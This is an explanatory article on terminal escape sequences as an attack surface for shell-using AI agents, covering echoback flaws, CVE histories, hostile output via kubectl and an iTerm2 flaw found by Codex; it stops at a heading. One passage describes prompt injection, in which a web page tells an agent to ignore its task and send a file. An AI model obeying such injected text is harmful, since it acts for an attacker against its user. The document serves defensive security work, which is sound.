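# Terminal control characters and escape sequences as an attack surface for AI agents that use a shell

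## How terminals, shells and agents read the same bytes

A terminal is a text window in which a person types commands to a computer and reads the results. Control characters, such as backspace and carriage return, cause an action and print nothing. Escape sequences are runs of characters, usually starting with the escape character, that a terminal interprets as instructions, such as changing the colour, moving the cursor, erasing a line or renaming the window. Both travel in the same stream as ordinary text, so anyone who can get text onto another person's screen may be able to send instructions to that person's terminal. Security researchers have published attacks that work this way since the 1990s.

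Shell-operating agents, such as Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, are programs in which a language model proposes or runs commands in a shell. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the commands, returns their output to the model and draws the user's screen. The user sees what the terminal has drawn, while the model receives text that may include characters the terminal acted on, skipped or overwrote. The model's own output usually appears on the user's screen too.

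MacInnis, Baysal and Lanza (2025) note in *Terminal Lucidity* that every major platform now ships with a terminal, since Windows 11 made Windows Terminal its default command-line environment. The terminal questions they studied, all from one question-and-answer site, had drawn about 40 million views.

### From keystroke to screen

In the 1970s a terminal was a machine with a screen and a keyboard, connected by a wire to a computer that many people used at once. The best remembered is the VT100, from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A modern terminal emulator, such as xterm, iTerm2 or Windows Terminal, is a program that imitates such a machine. It displays a command-line session and passes keystrokes to it. The shell, a separate program such as bash or zsh, interprets commands. It reads a line of text, identifies the program the line names and starts it.

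The pseudo-terminal, which replaces the wire, is the operating-system channel that carries bytes both ways between the emulator and the shell. The Linux manual page *pty(7)* describes it as a pair of virtual devices, one for each side. Whatever the emulator writes to its end reaches the program at the other end "as though it was input typed on a terminal", so the shell cannot check whether anyone pressed a key.

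In *What happens when you press a key in your terminal?*, Evans (2022) recorded every byte that passed between a terminal in a web browser and a server during a run of `ls`, the command that lists files. Pressing L and then S sent one letter each to the server, and each letter appeared on the screen only because the server sent it back. Enter sent a carriage return, and the server replied with a single stream containing a line break, an escape sequence, the name of the one file in the directory, another line break, another escape sequence and a fresh prompt. The two escape sequences switch off and on bracketed paste, a mode in which the terminal puts markers around pasted text so that a program can tell it from typing. Evans guessed that they had to do with colour, so seeing the raw bytes was not enough for her to tell what the terminal did with them.

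The terminal driver, a part of the operating system inside the pseudo-terminal, alters some bytes as they pass through. Arch Linux's *termios(3type)* lists its settings. On input, the driver can turn the carriage return from the Enter key into a newline, echo what the user types, hold a line until it is complete, and convert Ctrl-C into a signal that interrupts the running program. Shells and full-screen editors usually turn off line-holding and read each key as it is typed. On output, the driver can turn each newline into a carriage return plus a newline, which is why Evans's log shows both characters after the file name.

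The other output settings handle tabs, letter case and delays for slow hardware, and none of them removes escape characters. When the driver echoes a control character that the user typed, it can display it harmlessly as a caret and a letter, which is why Ctrl-C appears as ^C. The driver doesn't convert control characters in a program's output this way, so when a program prints a file unchanged, any escape sequences in the file reach the emulator intact.

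### Control characters and the direction of travel

ASCII, the 128-character code at the base of nearly all modern text, has 33 control characters. Evans (2024), in *ASCII control characters in my terminal*, sorted them by what handles them and found little pattern. The operating system's terminal driver handles some, and the rest go to the running program, which can respond to them in any way. Holding Ctrl and pressing a letter sends the letter's position in the alphabet, so Ctrl-C sends code 3 and Ctrl-M sends code 13, the same code as Enter.

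A control character's effect depends on whether it is keyboard input or program output. Code 3 interrupts a program when typed. *XTerm Control Sequences* (Moy, Gildea and Dickey, 2025), the reference for the xterm emulator, does not list it among the single-character functions for output. Code 13 is Enter when typed, but when a program prints it, it is a carriage return, which moves the cursor to the start of the current line. An attacker who controls only output can therefore repaint the screen, but cannot press Enter unless something sends those bytes back as input.

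### The four families of escape sequence

Controlling a screen takes more than thirty-three codes, and the main standard for the additional ones is ECMA's *Control Functions for Coded Character Sets* (1991), better known as ECMA-48. Its first edition dates from 1976, and the equivalent international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Control functions for coded character sets* (1992), is still in force.

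The most common kind of sequence starts with a control sequence introducer (CSI), usually the escape character followed by an opening square bracket. Numeric parameters may follow, and a final character identifies the function. For example, a program turns text red by printing the CSI, the number 31 and the letter m. The digits and the letter are printable characters, but the emulator does not draw them because the CSI has put it into a different state. Moy and colleagues explain that the emulator stays in that state until the sequence is complete or it receives a character that the format does not allow.

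The other three main families are strings. Each has an opening, some content and a terminator. Under ECMA-48, the meaning of the content is not fixed and "requires prior agreement between the sender and the recipient of the data".

| Family | Full name | What the standard fixes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Control sequence introducer | The format and a long list of functions | Moving the cursor, erasing, colour |
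| OSC | Operating system command | Opening and terminator | Window title, clipboard |
| DCS | Device control string | Opening and terminator | Programmable function keys, requests for settings |
| APC | Application program command | Opening and terminator | Private messages to a program; xterm ignores them |

Each of the four openings also has a one-character form, which some terminals accept in place of the two-character one. These forms belong to the C1 controls, which are single characters outside ASCII with codes 128 to 159. The C1 controls date from a time when each character was one byte. In UTF-8, now the usual encoding, the same byte values occur as the later parts of longer characters, so a lone C1 byte can look like damaged text. Moy and colleagues state that xterm does not act on a C1 control decoded from UTF-8. Some other emulators do, and a filter that looks only for the escape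 character would miss the control.

ECMA-48 is long, but it covers only part of what terminals do today. It defines cursor movement, erasing, scrolling, colour and a few status queries. DEC's terminals introduced saving and restoring the cursor position, line-drawing characters, double-height text and function keys that a program can redefine. Xterm added other features, including erasing lines that have scrolled off the top of the screen. *Standards for ANSI escape codes* also tentatively credits xterm with mouse reporting, bracketed paste and the sequence that copies text to the system clipboard. Other emulators have since adopted all three.

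The standard reserves some final characters for private use, as well as any parameter string that begins with one of four punctuation marks, and no device is expected to implement all of it. So nobody can tell from the standard alone what a given terminal will do with a given sequence.

Some sequences let a program query the terminal's cursor position or type, and ECMA-48 defines the format of both replies. DEC and xterm added more queries, including requests for current settings and for the values in xterm's own configuration. The emulator can reply only by writing to its end of the pseudo-terminal, where keystrokes also go. A program that sent a query will be waiting to read the reply, but if the query came from a text file that someone displayed, the shell receives the reply as if the user had typed it. This is called an echoback, and it is one way for terminal output to become input.

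### Why text and instructions share a channel

A VT100 terminal had one line to its computer, so screen commands had to travel down that line along with the text. The scope of ECMA's standard describes control functions as intended for use "embedded in character-coded data". Terminal emulators kept this arrangement because forty years of programs depended on it.

It also has advantages. Full-screen editors, progress bars and coloured error messages need only a stream of bytes, so they work in any emulator that understands the sequences and over any connection that carries bytes. MacInnis and colleagues find it "somewhat remarkable" that window titles and colours keep working over SSH, the standard tool for logging in to another machine, and point out that a remote system can therefore change the title or colours of a local window. A program on a remote server can even put text on the local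 clipboard.

An agent's harness also uses escape sequences to draw its interface. GitHub's *From pixels to characters*, an account of the opening animation in Copilot CLI, explains that a terminal has no canvas or built-in frames, so the program has to repaint every frame with cursor movements and new text. Three seconds of animation took more than 6,000 lines of code, most of which handled accessibility and differences between terminals. A terminal that refused all escape sequences would be safe from them but couldn't display the agent's interface. The harness's own sequences have to get through while others are blocked, but the two look alike by the time they reach the emulator.

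### Where the agent sits

When an agent runs a command, the output commonly goes to both the model and the user's screen, instead of only to the screen as when a person runs it. In the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects agents to code editors, the editor's side runs the command. The output goes into the response to the model, and the editor should keep displaying it to the user even after the agent has finished with it. The protocol also makes the editor's side responsible for checking the commands it runs, whatever permission the agent has asked for.

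In the simplest design, the harness runs a command, collects its output through a pipe (a one-way channel between programs) and hands the model a string, without using a terminal emulator. AWS's *Shell execution* describes a roughly similar one-shot mode for agents in Amazon's cloud, which runs each command in a fresh shell and streams back the output with an exit code. The terminal tool of the code editor Zed, in *terminal_tool.rs*, also runs one line of shell and returns the combined output, up to 16 kilobytes. An escape sequence in such a string has had no effect yet, but it may take effect later if the harness prints the string to the user's terminal without sanitizing it (removing, replacing or visibly encoding the dangerous characters).

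According to Google's *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI*, the Gemini CLI harness runs each command in its own background pseudo-terminal, which lets text editors and system monitors work normally. It then streams snapshots of that hidden screen to the user, including the text, colours and cursor position. The harness therefore acts as a terminal emulator first, and the user's real emulator displays the result. A sequence that moves the cursor changes the snapshot, but one with effects beyond the screen, such as a clipboard write, reaches the user's emulator only if the harness reproduces it.

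The third design uses a live terminal. Roo Code, an agent that runs as an extension for the editor VS Code, can work with or without one, according to its *shell integration* documentation. With the recommended setting, it runs commands in a background process and shows the output in the chat. With the setting off, it runs them in the editor's own terminal, with the user's shell profile. The output then goes directly to a terminal emulator, which interprets the escape sequences before the harness can clean it. The editor finds where a command's output begins and ends by looking for markers that the shell prints, which are themselves OSC sequences.

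These designs carry different risks, and a single setting can switch a product between them, so knowing the product isn't enough to know which design applies. If the harness collects output through a pipe, the user's terminal is protected only until the harness prints that output. With a live terminal, the user sees the output's actual effect, but the model may receive a different version.

### Twelve bytes and three readers

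A harmless example shows how far the versions can drift apart. Take a file that contains the word "draft", a carriage return, the word "final" and a newline, twelve bytes in all. A user displays the file. The emulator draws "draft" in the first five columns, the carriage return moves the cursor back to column one, and "final" goes down on top, letter for letter. The screen shows

final

and nothing else. The file still holds both words, and a search for "draft" will find it. A carriage return erases nothing, so the trick depends on length: had the second word been "ok", the screen would have shown "okaft".

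A file might contain "draft" and "final", separated by a control character that makes the terminal write the second word over the first. The user sees only "final". If the harness passes on the raw output, the model receives both words and may well report both, which the user may take for a mistake. If the harness first renders the output on a hidden screen and passes on the resulting text, the model receives only "final". Its report then matches the user's screen, but both omit "draft". Progress bars routinely cause the same mismatch without any attack. When a download counter rewrites one line a hundred times, the user sees one line, but the model may receive a hundred.

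If the shell receives the same twelve bytes as typed input, it treats the carriage return as Enter and tries to run a command called "draft" and then another called "final". Neither exists on an ordinary system, so the user gets two error messages. The terminal, the shell and the model each process the bytes correctly under their own rules, so a person who approves something based on the screen has approved what the screen showed, which may differ from what the shell will run or what the model received.

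Conversely, a model can read invisible Unicode characters, such as tag characters and zero-width characters, which remain in the text even though most screens don't display them.

### Where untrusted bytes come from

Control characters can reach a terminal or an agent through ordinary work. A developer downloads someone else's code and the agent prints a file from it, or the agent fetches a web page. A web server copies part of a visitor's request into a log, which an administrator or the administrator's agent later reads. File names can also carry control characters, because Linux allows any byte in a name except the slash and the null character, and a program that lists a directory may print the names unchanged. The model's own output can contain them too, even when the model is working as intended, because it can copy characters from something it has read.

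Tool descriptions are a newer route. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, sends the harness each tool's name and a description written by whoever runs the server. The harness passes both to the model so that it can choose among the tools. The user may see all, part or none of the description.

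Text from any of these places can also affect the model itself. In a prompt injection, an AI system follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a web page might tell the agent to ignore its task and send a file somewhere. Escape sequences pose a similar problem, because in both cases commands and data arrive in one stream and the receiver has to tell them apart. A program can find and remove escape sequences because they have a fixed grammar and a recognizable first character, but an injected instruction is plain language with no special character to remove, and a model may follow it one time and ignore it the next. An attack can also combine the two, either by using injected text to make a model print a control character or by using an escape sequence to hide injected text from the user.

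Many of the published flaws of either kind have a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that identifies each recorded flaw by a year and a serial number. The number doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is or whether anyone has exploited it. Harmful behaviour may also have no CVE number, because the terminal's maker may not consider it a flaw if it matches the documentation.

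## Terminal replies that become typed commands

In an echoback, the shell receives the terminal's reply to a query as if the user had typed it. Suppose a text file contains a query, and a user displays the file with `cat`, which prints files unchanged:

1. `cat` prints the file, including the query, and exits.
2. The emulator acts on the query and writes its reply to the shell's input.
3. The shell prints a fresh prompt and reads its input, where the reply is already waiting.
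4. The shell handles the reply as typing. It may discard the opening characters as an unknown key, and the rest appears at the prompt.

A terminal's reply sometimes ends up on the command line by accident, when a program crashes between sending a query and reading the answer. The stray digits and semicolons are harmless because an attacker didn't choose them, but a reply that contains an attacker's text is dangerous. Some emulators let a program store text, such as a window title, and report it later on request. Others have repeated back queries they didn't recognize. According to *The Terminal Escapes* (2023), an account by the quantitative research firm G-Research of its search for such flaws, an attack needs both a way to get raw text onto the terminal and a bug or sequence that makes the terminal write a suitable string back.

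David Leadbeater, the engineer who carried out that search, calls an echoback "full" if the attacker can put any character in the reply, and "limited" if some characters, usually control characters, can't get through. The most important characters are newline and carriage return, which the shell treats as Enter. If the reply contains either one, the shell runs the line immediately, without the user pressing a key. Otherwise the text stays at the prompt until the user presses Enter or deletes it.

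If a program is still running in the terminal, that program, not the shell, receives the reply, but a Ctrl-C in the reply can stop the program. In one of G-Research's case studies, the user was running Python's built-in web server, which printed visitors' requests without filtering them. A hostile request made the iTerm2 emulator send back a Ctrl-C, which stopped the server, and then commands, which the shell ran. The attacker only had to send the server a request.

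### Window titles, 2003

Later researchers usually start from H D Moore's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (Digital Defense, 2003). Moore wrote in the disclaimer that "There is nothing new in this paper" and that the idea of attacking a terminal with hostile input was more than ten years old. Every issue he described was a feature documented in the manuals.

One of those features was the window title. DEC had introduced a sequence that sets it, which poses little risk by itself. But xterm and several related terminals also had a sequence that reports the current title, and the report appeared on the command line. An attacker could set the title to a command and then request the title. The xterm version of the flaw is CVE-2003-0063.

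The echoback was limited because most emulators kept carriage returns out of the title, so the user still had to press Enter to run the command. Moore considered this a small obstacle because the attacker also controls the screen. An escape sequence can make the waiting command invisible, and plain text can ask the user to press Enter to continue. PuTTY, a terminal for Windows, also put the title on the command line, but Moore found no way to hide the command there.

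The paper lists eight programs as vulnerable and four as safe, with aterm on both lists. When a reader asked about it on the Bugtraq mailing list, Moore (2003), in *Re*, confirmed that aterm had no title reporting. That leaves seven vulnerable programs out of eleven. Much of the pattern comes from shared code. Hanterm began as a direct copy of xterm, and Eterm's developers took much of their code, including its problems, from xterm and rxvt. Konsole and gnome-terminal had their own code and fewer features, and SecureCRT emulated only the features it needed. Aterm was based on rxvt, but its developers had removed many of the dangerous features.

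Moore placed the responsibility on the emulator. Users can't be sure that every command-line tool strips escape sequences, so he wanted emulators to disable by default any feature that reaches files or the command line. Nearly all emulators eventually did this for title reporting, but new projects have made the same mistake. *Don't Trust This Title* (Gerzi, 2022) describes a 2015 flaw in the Terminology emulator that was worse than the original because the title could contain a newline, which made the shell run the command without the user pressing Enter. Ghostty, a much newer emulator, had the 2003 form of the flaw, in which the user has to press Enter. Its developers patched it on December 31, 2024, according to Netsecurity's *Code execution through Ghostty window title*.

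### The request that xterm repeated, 2008

Paul Szabo found a more serious echoback in xterm at the end of 2008. A program can request the current value of an xterm setting by sending a device control string (DCS) that names it. If xterm didn't recognize the name, it replied with whatever the program had sent. Szabo (2009) pointed out in *Bug#510030* that an attacker could put such a string in an email to the victim, or get it into a system log that an administrator would later read.

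This was a full echoback because the string could contain newlines. *CVE-2008-2383 xterm* (Cox, 2009) gives the official description, which has newline characters on both sides of a command name, so the shell would receive Enter, the command and Enter again. Cox, who handled the flaw at Red Hat, found that the xterm in an old Red Hat release was not exploitable. That version supported the same request, but its parser didn't allow control characters inside a device control string, as later versions did. The attack therefore depended on two faults, a reply that repeated the request and a parser that allowed newlines in it.

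Szabo's patch changed a few lines so that xterm would include text in its reply only if it had recognized the request. Debian's advisory, *New xterm packages fix remote code execution* (Weimer, 2009), classed the problem as a design flaw. Debian also disabled two groups of xterm sequences by default, one for window operations and one for fonts.

The font setting was there because Szabo ended his report with a list of other sequences that worried him, including one that sets a font and one that requests the font's name. He didn't know whether they were dangerous. Almost fourteen years later, *CVE-2022-45063* (Leadbeater, 2022) showed that the font query was dangerous. If a program requested a font that didn't exist, xterm kept the old font but returned the requested name in its next reply.

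This echoback was limited because the name couldn't contain control characters, but an attacker didn't need Enter to run a command. Xterm ended its reply with a control character that, in one editing mode of the Zsh shell, expands the text on the line and can run a command embedded in it. Leadbeater admitted that this configuration was "somewhat obscure". Debian and Red Hat users were safe unless they had turned font operations back on, which he credited to the foresight in Szabo's report. Xterm left font operations on by default until patch 375 fixed the flaw, so some Linux distributions shipped a vulnerable configuration.

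The case shows that "limited" is less reassuring than it sounds. Although the emulator's developers can know which characters a reply may contain, they can't know how every shell will handle them in every editing mode.

### The audit of 2022 and 2023

The font flaw was one result of Leadbeater's audit of mainly open-source emulators, which ran through late 2022 and 2023. He wrote in the abstract for his 2023 DEF CON talk, *Terminally Owned*, that it was time to revisit this kind of flaw, twenty years after Moore's paper.

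Much of Leadbeater's work was checking whether other emulators had a version of a published flaw. He also read DEC's old manuals, tried sequences on a real DEC terminal, the VT520, and fuzzed xterm by feeding it large amounts of malformed input to see what broke. For many of the terminal flaws, he then looked for a common program that would print an attacker's text unfiltered, to see whether the attack would work end to end. He later released a tool that runs as an SSH server and tests any terminal that connects to it for known flaws.

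He sorted his findings into classes. Some sequences work as documented but still mislead the user, for example by hiding text. Others are queries that lead to echoback. He also found memory errors in parsing, strings that the emulator passes to another program without escaping them, ways to crash or freeze the terminal, and leaks, such as a remote machine reading the clipboard.

The audit produced ten CVEs against terminal emulators. Leadbeater's own list has twelve entries, because it also includes a flaw in `less`, a program that shows long text one page at a time, and one in the OpenBSD operating system's console. These are the ten:

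| Emulator | CVE | Function at fault | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEmu | CVE-2022-46387 | Reporting the window title | Full echoback |
| ConEmu | CVE-2023-39150 | Reporting the window title, after an incomplete fix | Echoback with some control characters |
| iTerm2 | CVE-2022-45872 | Answering an invalid settings request | Nearly full echoback |
| mintty | CVE-2022-47583 | Answering an invalid settings request | Full echoback |
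| SwiftTerm | CVE-2022-23465 | Answering an invalid settings request | Full echoback |
| mintty | CVE-2023-39726 | Reporting the font | Full echoback |
| xterm | CVE-2022-45063 | Reporting the font | Limited echoback |
| xterm | CVE-2023-40359 | Reporting a stored name in an optional graphics mode | Echoback |
| Windows Terminal | CVE-2022-44702 | Setting the working directory | String passed to a command line |
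| rxvt-unicode | CVE-2022-4170 | Setting the background | String passed to Perl |

Eight of the ten are echobacks, and most of those are variants of flaws from 2003 or 2008, partly because Leadbeater went looking for variants. Still, programs for Windows, macOS and Linux had these flaws. The count also leaves out some flaws. For example, the attack from Moore's paper worked unchanged on WezTerm, an emulator that didn't exist in 2003, but that flaw never received a CVE number.

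Attackers can sometimes use even a reply they barely control. When a program queries a colour, the emulator replies with numbers separated by slashes, which a shell may interpret as the path of a program. Leadbeater showed that an attacker who can also create files on the machine may be able to exploit this. The attack doesn't rely on an emulator bug, so switching off title and font reports doesn't help.

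### An error in the documentation

Leadbeater's *Terminally Owned* lists five emulators that repeated Szabo's flaw: iTerm2, SwiftTerm, mintty, Zutty and, in a limited form, kitty. In 2009 xterm's maintainers corrected the program but not its reference document, which still described the old reply to an invalid request. Developers of other emulators use that document as a specification, and several of them implemented the flaw from it.

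DEC never intended terminals to return the text of an invalid request. Leadbeater found that they should not do so according to the manuals, and his VT520 did not. The error therefore entered somewhere between DEC's design and xterm's description of it. In 2015, xterm itself behaved safely, but a developer who followed its documentation when writing a new emulator would have created a security hole. The maintainers corrected the document in 2023.

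G-Research notes that the 1979 American standard doesn't specify how a terminal should handle bad input, so each developer improvises. Leadbeater advises developers to copy the VT100, whose parsing rules enthusiasts have since reconstructed. Under those rules, a terminal ignores control characters inside an OSC string, such as a window title. WezTerm followed them, so the 2003 attack on it still needed the user to press Enter, whereas ConEmu accepted control characters in the title and ran the command without that keypress.

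Better documentation wouldn't have prevented every recent case. Kitty, a popular emulator with many sequences of its own, had three full or nearly full echobacks in 2026:

- An unusual sequence made kitty return an error message, which it sent to the shell unescaped and with a line ending attached. NVD's *CVE-2026-42850 Detail* adds that the victim had to be using a raw network tool such as netcat. Version 0.47.0 fixed it.
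- Kitty's reply to a colour query repeated the attacker's bytes, newlines included, until version 0.47.3, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-54057* (2026).
- Two of kitty's device-string functions wrote to the shell's input without checking who had sent the data. One accepted printable characters and the other supplied a newline, so that together they could run a command, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72913* (2026) describes. Version 0.48.2 fixed it in August.

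A reviewer who checked one function at a time could easily miss the last of these, because neither function was a full echoback by itself.

### When the terminal passes the string on

Two flaws in the table arise from how the terminal emulator itself uses an OSC string, and don't involve the shell's input. The emulator may use the string as a folder name or build a command from it. If it passes the string to another interpreter without proper quoting, that interpreter can run the attacker's text as code.

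A shell can tell Windows Terminal which folder it is working in by sending an escape sequence borrowed from ConEmu. When the user duplicates a tab, Windows Terminal opens the new one in the same folder. For tabs running Linux under Windows, it did this by putting the folder's name into a command line. Leadbeater found that a quotation mark in the name could end the name early, so that the rest ran as a command. Nothing appeared at the prompt, and the command ran only when the user duplicated the tab. GCVE (2022), a public database of flaws, reproduces Microsoft's record, which lists a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and says the attack requires user interaction. Microsoft published the fix on December 13, 2022. The database also carries a May 2025 assessment in which the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

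The flaw in rxvt-unicode needed no action from the user beyond displaying the text. One of this emulator's Perl extensions lets a program change the window's background. The extension turned the request into a small piece of Perl, quoted the attacker's text incorrectly, and ran the result. The extension loads automatically with certain display options, such as a transparent window, according to *CVE-2022-4170* (Leadbeater, 2022), so users may not have known they had it.

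Versions 9.25 and 9.26 were vulnerable. Version 9.30 wasn't, but only because the developers had mistyped a number in the function that handles the sequence, which stopped the function from responding to it. Leadbeater supplied a proper fix for the quoting and suggested that "paranoid people" remove the function altogether.

These flaws differ from echoback in where the command runs, since the emulator and shell are often on different machines. If a user has logged in to a server over SSH, an echoback types into the server's shell, and the command runs on the server. A string that the emulator itself passes on runs on the user's own computer. Moore had drawn the same distinction in 2003 for another feature, which let a sequence save the screen's contents to a file on the emulator's machine. The defences also differ. A shell could in principle recognize and discard unexpected replies, and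 Leadbeater published Zsh settings that do this, but no shell setting can help when the text never passes through the shell's input.

### Delivery through a trusted tool

In all of these attacks, the attacker must get the sequence onto the victim's screen. Few administrators would display a stranger's file with `cat`, but they routinely run other tools whose output includes text from strangers. The best-documented example is kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines.

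Eviatar Gerzi, a researcher at the security firm CyberArk, found that an ordinary user of OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, could put escape sequences in a project's display name. The sequences took effect in the terminal of anyone who listed the projects. Gerzi used them to recolour the screen and replace the listed data with his own. When he reported the problem, Red Hat's engineers told him that it also affected every other free-text field in OpenShift and in Kubernetes itself, including the messages attached to events, the system's record of what has happened.

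The Kubernetes security team asked him to file a public report and said it would treat the matter as a normal, non-security bug for now. What followed was slow:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2, 2021 | The public report appears |
| November 19, 2021 | The flaw receives a number, CVE-2021-25743 |
| January 7, 2022 | The CVE record is public, with a severity of 3.0 out of 10 |
| End of October 2022 | The maintainers merge a fix, which Leadbeater wrote |
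| Version 1.26.0 | Users receive the fix in a release |

*ANSI escape characters in kubectl output are not being filtered* (Kubernetes, 2021) gives the flaw a low score, which is defensible for kubectl alone, where the flaw lets someone mislead an administrator about what is on the screen. Leadbeater then combined it with flaws in terminals. He found that any container can leave a message when it stops by writing to a particular file, and that kubectl prints the message when an administrator asks for details. An attacker who had broken into one container, with no access to the Kubernetes controls, could therefore send sequences to the administrator's terminal. He demonstrated this on Windows Terminal, using the working-directory flaw. G-Research reports that he also built a demonstration container that covered five terminal flaws.

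One attack combined a flaw scored 3.0 with another scored 7.8, and neither record describes their combined effect because each maintainer had assessed only their own program. The same gap appears elsewhere in the audit. Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability that `nslookup`, its tool for looking up internet addresses, prints control characters from the answers it receives. The developers of `top`, which lists running programs, were not convinced that unfiltered program names were a security problem. Developers of such tools can argue that a sound terminal would make their output safe, while terminal developers can argue that programs should clean their output. Users who run an unfiltered program in a vulnerable terminal are left unprotected.

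The kubectl fix, *Escape terminal special characters in kubectl* (Leadbeater, 2022), is short. It replaces the escape character and the carriage return with visible stand-ins in tables, event listings, custom columns and detailed descriptions. It doesn't change the command for reading logs, although a Kubernetes developer had pointed out during the discussion that this command was also affected. Red Hat's bug tracker lists the change as a partial fix. After the release of version 1.26.0, a maintainer for Fedora, Red Hat's community distribution, was still waiting to hear whether the Kubernetes project would add the fix to versions 1.23 to 1.25. The openSUSE distribution included the patch in its own package of version 1.25.

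Git for Windows was vulnerable because of two programs bundled with it, `less` for showing long output and mintty as its terminal. At the time of the audit, `less` let some raw sequences through and mintty had a full echoback, so running `git log` on a hostile project could give an attacker control of the user's machine. G-Research stresses that Git's own code had no flaw. Updating wasn't simple either, because Microsoft's Visual Studio can install Git for Windows but doesn't update it.

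G-Research advises developers of command-line tools to escape every control character except tabs and newlines. This advice applies equally to an agent's harness. Many tools still don't follow it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 156 recorded flaws in which a program fails to neutralize escape or control sequences. One, published on October 12, 2026, is in the package manager Hex, which printed text from the package server straight to the terminal. Anyone who published a package could therefore send such sequences to the terminals of people who looked it up.

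## Code execution from displaying a file in iTerm2

Between June 2024 and November 2026, researchers disclosed at least three flaws in iTerm2, a free terminal emulator for macOS, that could make displayed text run as commands on the user's computer. CVE-2026-41253 has the fullest public record. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found it, and Nguyen (2026) described it in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, written for the security firm Calif, which worked with OpenAI on the project.

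### A helper that any text could imitate

In an SSH session, a terminal emulator normally just displays the bytes it receives and has little information about the remote machine. iTerm2's SSH integration is meant to provide more. The user usually starts the session with a special iTerm2 command, and iTerm2 sends a small script called the conductor to the remote machine over the connection. iTerm2 can then use the conductor to identify the user's shell there, check for Python, change directories, upload files and run commands.

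The conductor has no network connection of its own. It prints its messages as escape sequences in the session's ordinary output, and iTerm2 extracts them. iTerm2 sends its requests by writing them to the pseudo-terminal, where `ssh` reads them and forwards them to the remote machine.

iTerm2 didn't check whether these messages came from a real conductor, so any text that reached the screen could imitate one and start the exchange. Nguyen names files, server responses, login banners and messages of the day as possible carriers, and his demonstration used a text file displayed with `cat`. iTerm2 sent its usual opening queries, the file contained prepared replies, and iTerm2 then sent a command for the conductor to run.

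In a real session, that command would run on the remote machine. Here there was no `ssh` program to forward it, so the local shell treated iTerm2's requests as typed input. In the echobacks of 2003 and 2008, the shell received the emulator's replies rather than its requests.

### Why the attack needed a second file

iTerm2 encodes its requests in base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The conductor decodes them, but a shell doesn't. The local shell therefore received lines of apparent gibberish, tried to run them as commands and failed.

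An attacker could influence the last of these lines because iTerm2 built that request partly from details in the forged announcement. But the attacker's input went through the encoding, so the attacker couldn't directly write a command with spaces and options. At most, Nguyen's demonstration produced a short string that was also a valid file path. If the user's working directory contained a program with that name, the shell ran it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail* (2026) includes this condition in the official description.

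The attack therefore required two files, and the user had to display one while working in the folder that held the other. Nguyen's demonstration supplied both in a zip archive. A login banner could start the false exchange but couldn't put a program on the user's disk, so the remote delivery methods he lists are a weaker threat than the archive.

An attacker who places a program on someone's disk still needs a way to run it, because unpacking an archive doesn't run what is inside. A cautious user may well read the readme before deciding whether to run anything, and with this flaw, displaying the readme in iTerm2 triggered the program.

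### The argument over severity

iTerm2's author, George Nachman, replied in the discussion of the article on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He accepted that the flaw could be one link in a longer attack but called the title's claim "massively overblown". His patch had described the problem as "hypothetical", a word that survives in the CVE record. The article's author answered that he had published precisely to show that it wasn't hypothetical.

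The working demonstration settles that point in Nguyen's favour. It is less clear how many people were at risk, and forum users disagreed about whether an ordinary installation was vulnerable. One argued that the feature was optional and off by default, and failed to reproduce the attack on his own machine, which had an unusual setup. Another installed iTerm2 on a fresh computer without the optional shell scripts and reported that the attack worked. The second report fits Nguyen's explanation better, because the attack never used the real conductor. It needed only the part of iTerm2 that listens for a conductor, so it didn't matter whether the user had ever started an SSH session with one.

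The official assessments reflect the setup that the attack requires for each victim. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as medium, at 6.9 out of 10. GCVE (2026) includes CISA's April 20 assessment that a demonstration exists, that an attacker can't automate the attack, and that a successful attack has total technical impact.

### Twenty days between the fix and the release

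| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30 | Calif reports the flaw to iTerm2 |
| March 31 | A fix appears in iTerm2's public source code |
| April 17 | Nguyen publishes his account, with a working demonstration |
| April 18 | The CVE record appears |
| April 20 | iTerm2's developer builds stable version 3.6.10, which contains the fix |

The date of the stable release comes from VPNCentral's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution through SSH integration*, which reports that the release notes mention hardening against "in-band signaling abuse". Mend.io's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) also gives the 3.6.10 series as the first fixed one. It lists affected versions back to one numbered for July 2011, probably because nobody had worked out when the flaw was introduced.

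Many readers objected to the publication date. On April 17, no stable release included the fix. A commenter on Calif's blog said the firm should have waited until users had the fix or explained why it couldn't. A reader on Hacker News pointed out that eighteen days is much shorter than the usual wait before disclosure, and that attackers could learn far less from the patch than from the article.

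After the fix became public, Calif responded by trying to rebuild the attack from scratch using only the patch. It succeeded, and the new version worked very much like the original. Calif published the prompts it had used, and the article's author confirmed on the forum that he had rebuilt the attack by prompting a language model. He believed that anyone watching iTerm2's source code could do the same.

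This is good evidence that a patch can be enough, though the authors had an easier task than an outsider would. They knew that this change fixed a security flaw, and they already had a working attack to compare with. An outsider would first have to pick the change out from all the others. Several commenters thought that this was no longer much of an obstacle, because an attacker with money can have a model examine every change to every project of interest. Others replied that well-funded attackers have always studied patches, including those for closed-source programs, by comparing the software before and after an update. On this view, models lower the cost, so more people can afford to try.

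If attackers could work out the exploit from the patch alone, users were exposed for twenty days, seventeen of them before the article was published. The objectors are right that publication made the last three days more dangerous, since it gave a working attack to people who would never have read the source code. It also seems to have sped up the release of the fix. Nachman wrote that he was on a family holiday and would release a fix when he got back, and the new version came out within days of the article.

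Projects usually avoid the gap by preparing the release privately and publishing it at the same time as the source change. That is easier for a company with a security team than for iTerm2, which one commenter said a single man has maintained in his spare time for fifteen years. The commenter worried that small projects can't win this kind of race, and that some will stop publishing their source code.

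### AI systems as finders

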